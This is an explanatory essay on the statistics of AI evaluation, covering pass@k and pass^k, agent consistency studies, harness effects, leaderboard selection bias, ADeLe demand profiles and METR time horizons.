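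A tester doesn't know p and has to estimate both statistics from recorded runs. Suppose the tester made n runs at an item, of which c succeeded. The standard estimator for pass@k considers every possible way of picking k of those n runs and finds the share that contains at least one success:

estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs that all failed. The matching estimator for pass^k is C(c, k) / C(n, k). With ten runs and two successes, the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%.

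Putting the observed success rate, c/n, into the formula for pass@k gives an estimate that is too low on average. In the same example, this shortcut gives 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. If an item's true success rate is 50% and the tester makes five runs, the shortcut gives 89% for pass@5 on average, but the true value is 97%. The shortcut also overestimates pass^k on average. The counting estimator has neither bias, but it needs at least k runs. When n equals k, it can only return 0 or 1 for each item, so the figure becomes precise only when averaged over many items.

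Pass@k suits work in which failures do little harm. When every run takes effect, pass^k is a better fit. For example, an agent that needs four attempts to make a correct booking may leave three wrong ones behind, and pass@4 would still count the task as a success.

If a developer publishes only pass@k, readers cannot tell exactly how often a single attempt succeeds or how often all k attempts do. The programmer Simon Willison noted that OpenAI reported 99.2% "within four attempts" for GPT-6 Astra on a reverse-engineering test, in which the model works out what a compiled program does. If the attempts were independent, the success rate for a single attempt could have been anywhere from 70% to 99.2%, and the rate of succeeding in all four from 24% to 99.2%. The low ends apply if every item was equally difficult for the model, and the high ends if it always solved some items and never solved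 the rest.

Independence is also an assumption. It is reasonable for separate runs that start afresh, but not for runs in which the agent can see its earlier attempts, or for agents that check one another's work. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so multiplying their separate failure rates would make a joint failure look much rarer than it was.

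### How consistent agents are

Rabanser and colleagues did the most systematic of these studies of repeated runs. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding information on the web and working with files. In τ-bench, an agent handles customers' requests by changing bookings and issuing refunds. They used 26 of its airline tasks, leaving out 24 in which others had found errors. Each model attempted each task five times under identical conditions, and again with rewordings, deliberate tool faults and changes to data formats.

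From these runs they calculated twelve measures, in four groups: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. The measure closest to pass^k is outcome consistency:

outcome consistency = average over items of (2p̂ − 1)²

Here p̂ is the share of an item's runs that succeeded. An item scores 1 if its runs all succeed or all fail, and 0 if exactly half succeed. System A scores 1 at levels 1, 2 and 5 and 0.36 at levels 3 and 4, for an average of 0.74. System B scores 0.04 at every level. A's score is higher partly because it always fails at level 5, and a system that failed every run of every item would score 1. Rabanser and colleagues designed the score this way to measure reliability separately from ability, so a buyer reading the consistency score always needs to see the success rate as well.

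Those values for A and B are calculated from their true success rates. With five runs per item, chance makes the systems look more consistent than they are. An item's expected score rises by 4p(1 − p)/5, so on average B would score about 0.23 instead of 0.04, and A about 0.80 instead of 0.74. A would still score higher than B, but a low score from five runs is not comparable with one from fifty.

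The other measures cover different kinds of unreliability. For robustness, the researchers divide the success rate under altered conditions by the ordinary success rate, and cap the result at 1. If rewording the instructions lowers the success rate from 60% to 48%, robustness is 0.8. Predictability depends on the agent's estimate of whether it has succeeded. When an agent claims 80% confidence, it should be right about 80% of the time, and it should be more confident when it succeeds than when it fails.

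The main finding is that reliability improved much less than accuracy over 24 months of model releases. Overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Outcome consistency remained low for all the models, which often failed at tasks they had succeeded at before. They tended to choose similar kinds of action each time but in a different order. Most coped well with faults in their tools, but many did worse when given reworded instructions with the same meaning. Calibration, the match between stated confidence and results, improved noticeably.

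Larger models were generally better calibrated and more robust, but smaller ones were often at least as consistent. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more ways to attempt a task, and so varies more from run to run. If they are right, a customer who upgrades to a more capable model may get a higher success rate but less predictable behaviour.

### Why safety has its own score

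The researchers average consistency, robustness and predictability into one reliability score, but they leave safety out. They argue that safety violations are "inherently a tail phenomenon", so an average would conceal them. Their safety score is:

safety = 1 − (probability of a violation × average severity of violations)

Severity is 0.25 for a minor violation, 0.5 for a medium one and 1 for a serious one. Suppose an agent commits a serious violation in 1% of tasks and no other violations. Its safety score is 0.99. If its other scores are 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8, their average is 0.77. Including safety would raise the average to 0.82, even though the agent does serious harm in one of every hundred tasks. Rabanser and colleagues instead treat safety as a hard constraint, so good scores elsewhere cannot offset violations.

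Their separate safety score has a similar weakness because it is also an average. An agent with a minor violation in 4% of tasks also scores 0.99. Their breakdown by severity for τ-bench is more useful to someone worried about disasters. It shows that recent models commit fewer violations overall, that serious ones are rare, and that wrong charges and refunds are the most common kind.

Rabanser and colleagues list several limits of their study. Their two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do, and they used only one harness for each, so a different harness might have produced a different pattern. A language model judged the safety violations and may have made mistakes. The choice of measures and weights was subjective. They set the temperature to zero where a model allowed it, which may make agents look more reliable than they are at the settings that give the best accuracy.

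The study also doesn't strictly search for the worst case. It deliberately excludes attackers, and most of its twelve measures are averages. A user whose phrasing confuses the agent could get much worse results than the robustness score suggests. Five runs at 26 tasks are enough to show that results vary, but too few to reveal very rare failures. At most, the data show that ordinary inconsistency is common, so one success doesn't prove that an agent will succeed again.

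### Elicitation and harnesses

*Elicitation* is the effort a tester puts into bringing out a system's best performance through prompts, tools and repeated attempts. Too little elicitation can make a capable model look incapable. GPT-6 Astra's results on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games show this unusually clearly, because ARC Prize tested the same model under two harnesses at six settings of reasoning effort.

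| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Under the Standard harness, which kept only Astra's own notes, the best of the six scores is 18 points above their average. Under the Provider Adapter, the gap is less than 2 points. The harness mattered far more than the effort setting. Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort under the Provider Adapter than at maximum effort under the Standard harness.

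Better elicitation also cost less. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, and the 62.7% run cost $26,098. On the games that Astra solved under both harnesses, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and took less than a third of the time. Anyone who saw only the Standard results might have concluded that Astra needed far more computing power to master the games, when it mainly needed a better way to keep track of its work.

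ARC Prize says the harnesses serve different purposes. The Standard one gives every developer's model the same minimal interface, so it supports comparisons between models. The other shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. ARC Prize now publishes both results with labels, but people who repeat the scores sometimes drop the labels. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model. Sol's figure came from the Standard harness, under which Astra scored 62.7%. Astra was still far ahead, but the mismatched comparison added 37 points to its lead.

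For a test of dangerous capabilities, the higher figure is usually the relevant one, provided that users could get or build the same harness. A low score under a basic harness is weak evidence that a model can't do something. But the tester has to say what the harness contributed. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness that let it write and execute code, and Astra built its own maze solvers and planning programs. ARC Prize describes those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and warns against comparing them with its human tests, where people had no such tools.

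### Completed attempts and average progress

A best case is easier to interpret when the report also gives the typical result. AISI gives both for its network ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model tries to take over. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was the first to complete the whole range, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts, and that it completed 22 steps on average.

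Readers need both figures to see that Mythos Preview's lead in the average came largely from the three attempts it completed. Ten attempts at an average of 22 steps make about 220 steps in total, and the three complete attempts account for 96 of them. The other seven therefore averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than the average of 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, which never finished.

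The pass@k and pass^k estimators also apply here. If a model succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts, its estimated chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts is 71%, and its estimated chance of succeeding all three times is under 1%. The first figure is relevant to a security team asking whether an attacker with several tries might succeed. Someone hoping to use the model for routine security testing would care more about the second.

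AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. No model had completed Cooling Tower before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate. If the two versions of Mythos Preview had been equally good at The Last Ones, their results would still have differed by three or more completions about a quarter of the time. The success on Cooling Tower makes it more likely that the improvement was real. One valid completion of each range would have been enough to support the narrower claim that the model can complete it.

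AISI set different token limits for different purposes. On the ranges, it allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt and found that models were still making progress as they approached the limit. It allowed only 2.5 million tokens and a simple harness for its separate measure of progress over time, which uses shorter tasks. AISI acknowledges that this understates what models can do, but without the cap the newest models succeeded so often that the measure stopped working. Testers looking for a best case should raise the budget until the results stop improving, but they have to keep it fixed to measure a trend.

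Even the best result may understate what a system can do. AISI called its Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), and better tools, a bigger budget or human guidance might have improved them. But other conditions made the task easier than a real attack. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The results are therefore a minimum for what these models can do on that network, not for how often they would succeed against a real company with a security team.

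### The highest of several noisy scores

Reporting extremes also introduces what statisticians call *selection bias*. When a tester measures several systems and reports the highest score, that score is likely to reflect luck as well as ability, so it overstates the system's true level.

Suppose the systems are equally good and their scores vary independently around the true value in a bell curve. If σ is the standard error of one score, the best of two scores is on average 0.56σ too high, the best of ten 1.54σ and the best of fifty 2.25σ. System B has a standard error of 4.9 points on its 100 items, so the best of ten passes through the test would average about 67.5% instead of 60%. System A's results vary less, so its best of ten would average about 64%. If a developer reported only the best pass for each, B would appear to be more than three points ahead on average, even though the systems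 are equally good.

The best-known dispute over selection bias concerns Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. Visitors type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. The operators turn the votes into scores with a Bradley–Terry model. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some developers privately tested many versions of a model on the site and published only the one they preferred. The researchers identified 27 private versions that Meta tested between January and March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 that Google tested in the same period.

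Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B, to show that luck alone could raise a model's score. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which makes the Aya models and competes on the leaderboard.

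LMArena, which runs the site, first replied that it publishes a score only for the model a developer releases. Willison objected that a developer can still test dozens of versions and release whichever scored highest. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* answers that any developer may test as many versions as the site has room for, and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. It also argues that the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so their scores differed by no more than ordinary noise.

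LMArena is right about the noise. The intervals were about 21 points either side, which implies a standard error of about 11 points, so a gap of 17 between identical copies is unremarkable. But this does not answer the criticism, because selection bias arises from this kind of noise. With this much noise, a developer who submitted two identical copies and kept the better one would gain about 6 points on average, and one who submitted 27 would gain about 22.

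The two sides also disagree about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten versions in their summary, but about 50 points from twenty in the body of the paper. LMArena says the simulated gain depended on a spread between versions that the researchers chose arbitrarily. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, which would give a model only about a 52% chance of winning a vote against an equally good one. An 11-point gain implies a standard error of about 5 points per score, less than half the error on the Aya models. Much of the disagreement is therefore explained by how many votes each version receives before the developer chooses.

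LMArena adds that the bias fades as new votes arrive, which is correct because the new votes play no part in the selection. If a developer chose a version using 3,000 votes and 3,000 more arrive, roughly half the bias remains. LMArena promised that when a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would label the score "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 fresh votes. A stricter remedy would be to calculate the published score from fresh votes alone. Singh and colleagues want LMArena to publish every score, including those of rejected versions, and to limit how many versions a developer can test at once, perhaps to three.

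Part of the gain from selection may be real. If the versions differ, the highest scorer is probably better than average at winning votes, and fresh votes will not remove that advantage. The 38-point gap between the two versions of the larger Aya model was probably more than luck. More votes of the same kind can't show whether such a model is better at anything besides pleasing the site's voters.

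### How many hidden versions a lead can survive

Readers of a leaderboard usually don't know how many versions a developer tried. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) therefore use the published lead to calculate the largest number of hidden versions the developer could have tested before the lead stopped being good evidence that any of them beats the rival.

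The bias in the best score depends on how similar the versions are. If every version gave identical answers, the developer would have nothing to select from. If the versions are equally good and their scores have correlation ρ, the bias is √(1 − ρ) times what it would be for independent scores. The best of 27 independent scores is about 2σ too high on average. With a correlation of 0.46 the excess is about 1.5σ, and with 0.90 it is about 0.6σ. In Yang and Chen's scenarios, 27 related versions need the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones.

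The correlation between versions is hard to measure because item-by-item results can overstate how closely the overall scores agree. In one family of related models that Yang and Chen trained, the versions' results had a correlation of 0.90 across all the test items together, but their overall scores had a correlation of only 0.46. The overall score gave equal weight to two benchmarks, one with 14,042 items and one with 1,319. With fewer items, the smaller benchmark had a much noisier average, and it accounted for 91% of the variance in the overall score. The versions agreed less on that benchmark, so noise could influence which version was selected more than one would expect from the item-by-item correlation.

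Yang and Chen then checked 394 claims on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a different site that ranks models by their average score on six benchmarks. Each claim was that a model was better than the one ranked directly below it. In 391 cases, the lead was too small to count as statistical evidence, even if the developer had tested only one version. So for most neighbouring ranks, ordinary sampling error is a bigger problem than hidden selection.

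Selection matters for the few leads that pass the first test. One third-placed model's lead would no longer be good evidence if its developer had tried three or more versions. The first-placed model's lead would remain good evidence after a larger search only if the hidden versions' scores were closely correlated, at 0.85 or more on the more cautious calculation. Outsiders can't check this correlation because only the developer has the scores of the versions it rejected.

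## The case for reporting performance as a function of difficulty

Someone about to give an AI system a job usually wants to know whether it will succeed, which they can't learn from its average score or its best result. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that scored 79.8% on AIME, an American school mathematics competition. Used as a prediction, this average gives the same 79.8% chance of success on a very easy AIME problem as on a very hard one, even when the user knows which is which. It is also a poor guide to the model's score on other mathematics tests.

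Hernández-Orallo and colleagues argue that a mean score depends on both the system and the test. Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, scored 62% on about 3,800 items that mainly require knowledge of natural science. If the test's author had included 500 copies of each of the 699 hardest items, the same model would have scored below 40%. Its success rate at each level of difficulty would not have changed, so a curve drawn through those rates would have been the same.

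*Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) uses the high jump to explain why performance should be reported as a function of difficulty. A coach who knows that an athlete can clear two metres can predict what will happen with the bar at three, but couldn't predict this from knowing only that the athlete has cleared 85% of attempts, because the bar may have been low. The paper adds that a weaker system with predictable failures can be easier to use than a stronger one with unpredictable failures, because people have to check everything the stronger one does.

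Differences in difficulty also help explain why researchers have disagreed about whether language models can reason. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the research by Zhou and colleagues, reports that the same model can score above 90% on one test of "reasoning" and below 15% on another, because the second is much more demanding.

### Fitting a characteristic curve

A *characteristic curve* shows a system's probability of success at each level of difficulty. To draw one, an evaluator chooses a feature that ought to make items harder, such as the specialist knowledge they require or the time they take people, and gives every item a value on it. The evaluator then calculates the success rate at each value and fits a smooth curve through the results. The usual choice is the logistic curve, which Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, write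 in this form:

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here b is the item's difficulty, θ is the system's ability and a is the slope. The curve crosses 50% where difficulty equals ability, and the slope determines how quickly the success rate falls around that point. With a very steep slope, the system succeeds at nearly everything below θ and fails at nearly everything above it. With a slope close to zero, the difficulty ratings are almost useless for predicting whether it will succeed.

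This formula fits System A well. With a position of 3.5 and a slope of 2.8, the curve gives success rates of 99.9%, 98.5%, 80%, 20% and 1.5% at the five levels. The true rates are 100%, 100%, 80%, 20% and 0%, so these two numbers describe A's performance almost completely.

System B's curve is flat at 60%, so a little noise can put its estimated position far outside the range of the test. Suppose that, by chance, B's measured success rate falls from 62% at level 1 to 58% at level 5. A logistic curve through those two rates crosses 50% at about level 13, on a scale that stops at 5. A report that listed only positions would give B an ability of 13 and A an ability of 3.5. A position is therefore hard to interpret without the slope, and it is unreliable when it lies far outside the test's range.

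### Difficulty from results or from a fixed scale

*Item response theory*, a family of methods from educational testing, estimates how difficult items are from test results. The analyst uses a table of which systems solved which items to estimate every system's ability and every item's difficulty together. An item counts as hard if only the most able systems solve it. NIST's mixed model of 22 language models estimates item difficulty in much the same way. Nobody has to decide beforehand what makes an item hard, and the estimates reflect how hard the items were for the systems tested.

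Difficulty estimates from item response theory may not hold for systems outside the group used to produce them. In the supplement to the version of their paper that *Nature* published in April 2026, Zhou and colleagues point out that all the estimates can change when the population does. Human populations are fairly stable, but a new generation of AI models appears every year. The supplement gives an example from factor analysis, a related technique that looks for a few underlying abilities behind many scores. One team found three such abilities in language models, and a few months later another team found a single general one, most likely because it had sampled different models. Item response theory in its ordinary form also can't predict the result on a new item, because the item's difficulty can't be estimated until several systems have attempted it.

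The alternative is to fix the difficulty scale before running the test, using written criteria or the time people need for each task. An evaluator can then draw a curve from one system's results, and it won't change when other systems are released. But the scale's designer may be wrong about what is hard for AI systems. A steep slope is evidence that the scale works for the system being tested, while a flat one suggests it may not.

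### The eighteen scales of ADeLe

Zhou and colleagues built the most ambitious set of fixed scales so far, called ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"). Each of its 18 rubrics describes in words how much of one thing an item demands, from 0 (none) to 5 or above. Eleven rubrics cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other minds, five cover fields of knowledge, and the other two cover how unusual the item is and how long it would take a competent person. A puzzle about how someone with a false belief will behave might be at level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

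The levels are meant to be absolute. Under the supplement's definition, a sample of 10^l people should have more than a 95% chance of including at least one who answers a level l question correctly.

The researchers collected 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 existing benchmarks. Rating them all by hand would have been too expensive, so they had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, apply the rubrics, which produced 289,944 ratings. To check these, five people rated a sample of items separately, then used the Delphi method to agree on a level for each. On an index where 1 means perfect agreement and 0.7 usually counts as good, agreement averaged 0.83 among the five people before their discussion and 0.86 between GPT-4o and their final ratings. The figure was 0.83 for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.74 for a much smaller Llama model.

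Agreement shows that people and models read the rubrics similarly, but not that the levels are right. The researchers accept that no correct answer exists to compare the levels with, and they regard success at predicting results as the other necessary test.

Most items make several demands at once, and covering every combination of levels would take at least 6^19 items, or about 600 trillion. Zhou and colleagues therefore draw a separate curve for each scale, using only items whose level is no higher on any other scale. For example, the point at level 3 on natural science uses items at level 3 on that scale and at most level 3 on the others. They leave out an item that needs level 3 science and level 5 logic, because a failure on it might have nothing to do with science.

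A system's ability on a scale is the level at which its fitted curve crosses 50%. Llama-3.1-405B's ability in natural science is 4.3, so it should succeed at about half of the items at that level, more of the easier ones and fewer of the harder ones. The 18 abilities form a profile that one can compare with the demands of a new item. In the researchers' example, a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and an item demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system will probably fail because its second ability is two levels too low, an explanation that an average could not provide.

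The profiles of the 15 models tested show that abilities on the knowledge scales depend mostly on a model's size. Models that reason step by step before answering, such as OpenAI's o1, do markedly better on logic, quantitative reasoning and understanding other minds, though only about 300 items test the last of these. In both the Llama and DeepSeek families, the largest model is barely better than the second largest on nearly every scale.

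Zhou and colleagues also used the scales to examine the benchmarks. A set of Chinese civil service examination questions, which other researchers use to test logical reasoning, required considerable ability on most of the other scales too. The items in several tests of reasoning about time were so similar in difficulty that the tests could not separate good systems from very good ones.

The ability estimates for the strongest models need more caution than the rest, because some are higher than 5 and the battery has few items at level 5 or above. To make every curve come down eventually, the team added an imaginary result, a success rate of zero at level 20, and gave it half the total weight in the fit. This is a reasonable way to keep a nearly flat curve from extending indefinitely, as B's does. But if the team had put the imaginary zero at level 10, the highest estimates would probably have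 been lower.

### Predicting single results

If demand levels capture what makes items hard, they should predict which items a model will get right. Zhou and colleagues tested this by training a statistical predictor for each model. Its only inputs were an item's 18 demand levels and a rating of how hard the answer is to guess, which is 75% for a question with four options. They compared these predictors with two that use the question's text. One uses word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words, and the other is a Llama model with 8 billion parameters that they trained for this task.

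They measured AUROC and calibration error. AUROC is the probability that a predictor gives a randomly chosen success a higher probability of success than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Calibration error is the average gap between the predicted probabilities and the actual success rates. The table gives the AUROC, with the calibration error in percentage points in brackets. For "new tasks" and "new benchmarks", the researchers kept whole tasks or benchmarks out of the training data.

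| Predictor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand levels | 0.84 (1.1) | 0.81 (2.2) | 0.75 (3.7) |
| Word embeddings | 0.81 (3.2) | 0.74 (4.7) | 0.48 (11.4) |
| Specially trained Llama | 0.84 (4.3) | 0.79 (7.5) | 0.69 (12.1) |
| One overall difficulty rating | 0.73 (0.1) | 0.70 (4.3) | 0.70 (9.0) |

These figures are averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones. Predicting a model's mean score for every item gives an AUROC of 0.5, because the prediction is the same for every item. On familiar tasks, the demand levels are no better than the trained Llama at separating successes from failures, though they give more accurate probabilities and their predictor trains in four seconds instead of 300 hours. Their main advantage is on new benchmarks, where word embeddings become useless.

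The figures in the first three rows come from the 2025 preprint, and those in the *Nature* version hardly differ. Its AUROCs for the demand levels are 0.838, 0.811 and 0.747, compared with 0.839, 0.810 and 0.747 in the preprint. (Two captions in the *Nature* supplement appear to have the labels for new tasks and new benchmarks the wrong way round.)

The comparison in the last row comes from the supplement and helps show how much the 18 rubrics contribute. The team asked GPT-4o to rate each item's difficulty from 1 to 5. On new benchmarks, that single rating achieved an AUROC of 0.70, about four fifths of the improvement over guessing that the full set of scales achieved. The rubrics did much better on calibration and on familiar tasks. They also help to explain a failure, whereas a single rating only indicates that the item was hard. A user who only wants to know which jobs to double-check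 might find the single rating good enough.

Six of the 19 ratings were also enough to reach 0.74 on new benchmarks, so many of the scales add little predictive power on the current items. The supplement shows, however, that the most useful scales differ between model families.

The headline figures are better evidence for the demand ratings than for the 18 curves, because the predictor in the table does not use the ability profile. It is a random forest, which combines many decision trees and can pick up complicated patterns among the ratings. In the supplement, the team predicted success from the profile alone, by comparing each ability with the matching demand and averaging the results. The AUROC on the battery fell from 0.84 to 0.76, and the calibration error rose from 1 point to nearly 11.

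The predictions are also weaker for reasoning models, the kind that matters most now. For GPT-4o, the AUROC drops only from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.83 on new benchmarks. For o1, it drops from 0.85 to 0.71, barely above the trained Llama's 0.70. Zhou and colleagues attribute much of the loss to gaps in their data, especially a shortage of items that strong models fail. They expect a larger battery to improve the predictions, which is plausible but can't be confirmed until someone builds one.

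Secondary accounts may overstate the results. Microsoft says the method predicts performance on new tasks with "approximately 88% accuracy" for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. This figure appears to be the AUROC of 0.88 for GPT-4o on familiar tasks. An AUROC of 0.88 does not mean that 88% of the predictions are right, and the AUROCs for unfamiliar material are lower.

### METR's time horizon

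The best-known functional summary in AI uses a single scale that needs no rubric. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the method, fits this curve to each agent's results:

P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the geometric mean of the times taken by people who completed the task. The equation is a logistic curve with the logarithm of t as the difficulty. The fit estimates two numbers for each agent, the slope β and the *50% time horizon* h, which is the task length at which the agent is expected to succeed half the time. Graded scores first have to be converted to passes or failures. For RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, METR set the pass mark at the average score of people who had worked for seven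 to nine hours, and treated every task as eight hours long.

An agent with a horizon of five hours succeeds at about half of the tasks that take people five hours. The agent itself may take much less time or much more, so the horizon is not the length of time it can work unsupervised. The unit, human time, is easy to understand and works for very different kinds of task. Using it has also shown a clear trend, with the horizon of the best agents doubling about every seven months in METR's first analysis.

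METR also reports an 80% horizon, the task length at which the fitted curve gives an 80% chance of success. For Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from November 2025, METR's original set of tasks gave a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Someone who needs an 80% success rate can therefore rely on the model only for tasks less than a tenth as long as those at which it has a 50% chance of success.

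Many users need a success rate much higher than 80%. The two horizons determine the whole logistic curve, with a slope β of 0.58 in natural logarithms, and so imply a horizon for any other success rate. Other S-shaped curves can pass through the same two points, and the table compares the logistic curve with one that statisticians often use, the cumulative normal curve.

| Success rate | Horizon with a logistic curve | Horizon with a normal curve |
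|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 h 49 min | 4 h 49 min |
| 80% | 27 min | 27 min |
| 90% | 6.7 min | 7.8 min |
| 95% | 1.9 min | 2.8 min |
| 99% | 7 s | 25 s |
| 99.9% | 0.1 s | 3 s |

The two curves are almost indistinguishable up to 90%, but at 99% one horizon is nearly four times the other. Both 99% horizons are read off the fitted curves rather than measured directly. A 99% horizon of seven seconds would mean that the model fails one in a hundred of the tasks that take a person about seven seconds. That may be true, but the curve is weak evidence for it. METR reports that the success rate jumps between tasks of under a minute and longer ones, which come from a different collection, so a smooth curve fits poorly around seven seconds.

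*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) raises the possibility of another shape. If an agent has the same chance of a fatal error in every minute of a task, its success rate halves with each additional stretch of length h:

P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

On the half-life curve, the 80% horizon is always 32% of the 50% horizon. For Claude Opus 4.5, this would make the 80% horizon 93 minutes instead of 27, and the 99% horizon about four minutes. The mismatch at 80% does not refute the half-life curve, because the 27-minute figure comes from a logistic fit. Deciding between the curves requires the results on individual tasks.

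In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed those results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They used item response theory to estimate how hard each task was for the systems, then fitted a spline, a flexible curve made of joined pieces, to show how that difficulty depends on how long the task takes people. METR's formula assumes that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of that time. The spline is close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes, where tasks that take people longer are hardly any more difficult for AI systems.

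Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The finding does not overturn the upward trend, but equal multiples of time cannot be treated as equal amounts of progress. Nguyen and Fithian's horizons also predict results left out of the fit better than METR's do. Nguyen and Fithian recommend that readers look at plots of how well time explains difficulty before relying on a horizon.

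The human times are another source of uncertainty. *BRIDGE* (2026) notes that METR's scale rested on timings for 170 tasks, from people who knew the field but had no prior context for the particular task. An employee who already knows the code might take far less time, so the same task would count as shorter. Each new benchmark also needs new human timings. *BRIDGE* proposes predicting these from the results of AI models instead, which would be much cheaper. But the scale would then depend partly on which models supplied the results, and one of the main attractions of a fixed scale is that it does not depend on other models.

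METR's method also has a ceiling. Locating the 50% point properly requires both tasks that the agent usually completes and tasks that it usually doesn't. Long tasks are scarce because each one occupies a skilled person for days, and tasks that are all rated at eight hours cannot show how success changes beyond eight hours. When an agent completes most of the longest tasks, its horizon lies beyond the range of the data, and the estimate depends on the assumed curve. METR's page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, as updated in May 2026, says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Claude Mythos Preview had by then reached "at least 16 hours". Later models may have much longer horizons, but the existing tasks could not measure the difference.

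### What a curve leaves out

A curve gives the average success rate at each level of difficulty, so it hides the variation among items at the same level. An agent with a five-hour horizon might succeed half the time at every five-hour task, or always succeed at half of them and never at the rest. The curve would be the same in both cases. The time a task takes people is not enough to separate the tasks the agent can do from those it can't, because AI systems fail at some spatial puzzles that people solve quickly and quickly do some things that would take people extremely long (*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*).

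The variation also means that a curve depends partly on the test, although it is less sensitive than a mean to the mix of easy and hard items. As Zhou and colleagues say, copying the hardest items 500 times leaves Llama's curve unchanged, because the copies are the same items. Replacing the copies with different items at the same level might move it. Suppose a model solves 70% of level 4 science items that need little logic and 40% of those that also need level 4 logic. Its science curve at level 4 would be at 55% on a test with equal numbers of each, but at 40% on a test with only the second kind. The rule about dominant demands does not prevent this, since it allows other demands to be equally high. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge in the supplement that their curves depend on how demands occur together in the battery.

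A demand that hardly varies in the test cannot yield a reliable curve. For example, most of ADeLe's benchmarks are at level 0 for spatial reasoning. Among the items where it was the dominant demand, failures did not become more common at higher levels, although they did on the other 17 scales. The researchers attribute this to the thin coverage. The fitting method still produces a falling curve and an ability score for spatial reasoning, because it includes an imaginary zero at level 20. On the radial plots of the profiles, this score looks as reliable as the other 17.

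Prunty and colleagues had a similar problem when they applied the approach to jobs. They profiled six AI systems on 18 capabilities they chose, including working memory and understanding other minds. Ideally they would have rated workplace tasks on the same 0 to 5 scales, but few workplaces have a collection of tasks to rate, and asking staff to rate every activity would have taken too long. Instead, 410 employees in six occupational fields judged how important each capability was to their work. The study combines these judgements with the profiles to give each system a suitability score for each activity.

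An average weighted by importance can hide a system's failure to reach a level that a job requires. For example, an invented job needs level 3 on three capabilities, with importance weights of 40%, 40% and 20%. One system has abilities of 5, 5 and 1, and another has 4 on all three. Their weighted averages are 4.2 and 4.0, so the first system appears more suitable, although it cannot meet the third requirement. Prunty and colleagues say that their scores do not test whether a system reaches a threshold, and they recommend using them to choose what to try in a pilot.

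They also found that workplace activities "converged on a shared cognitive core", meaning that employees in different fields considered much the same capabilities important. If two jobs have nearly the same weights, the six systems will rank in nearly the same order for both, however accurate the profiles are. The weights can then do little to show which jobs suit a system.

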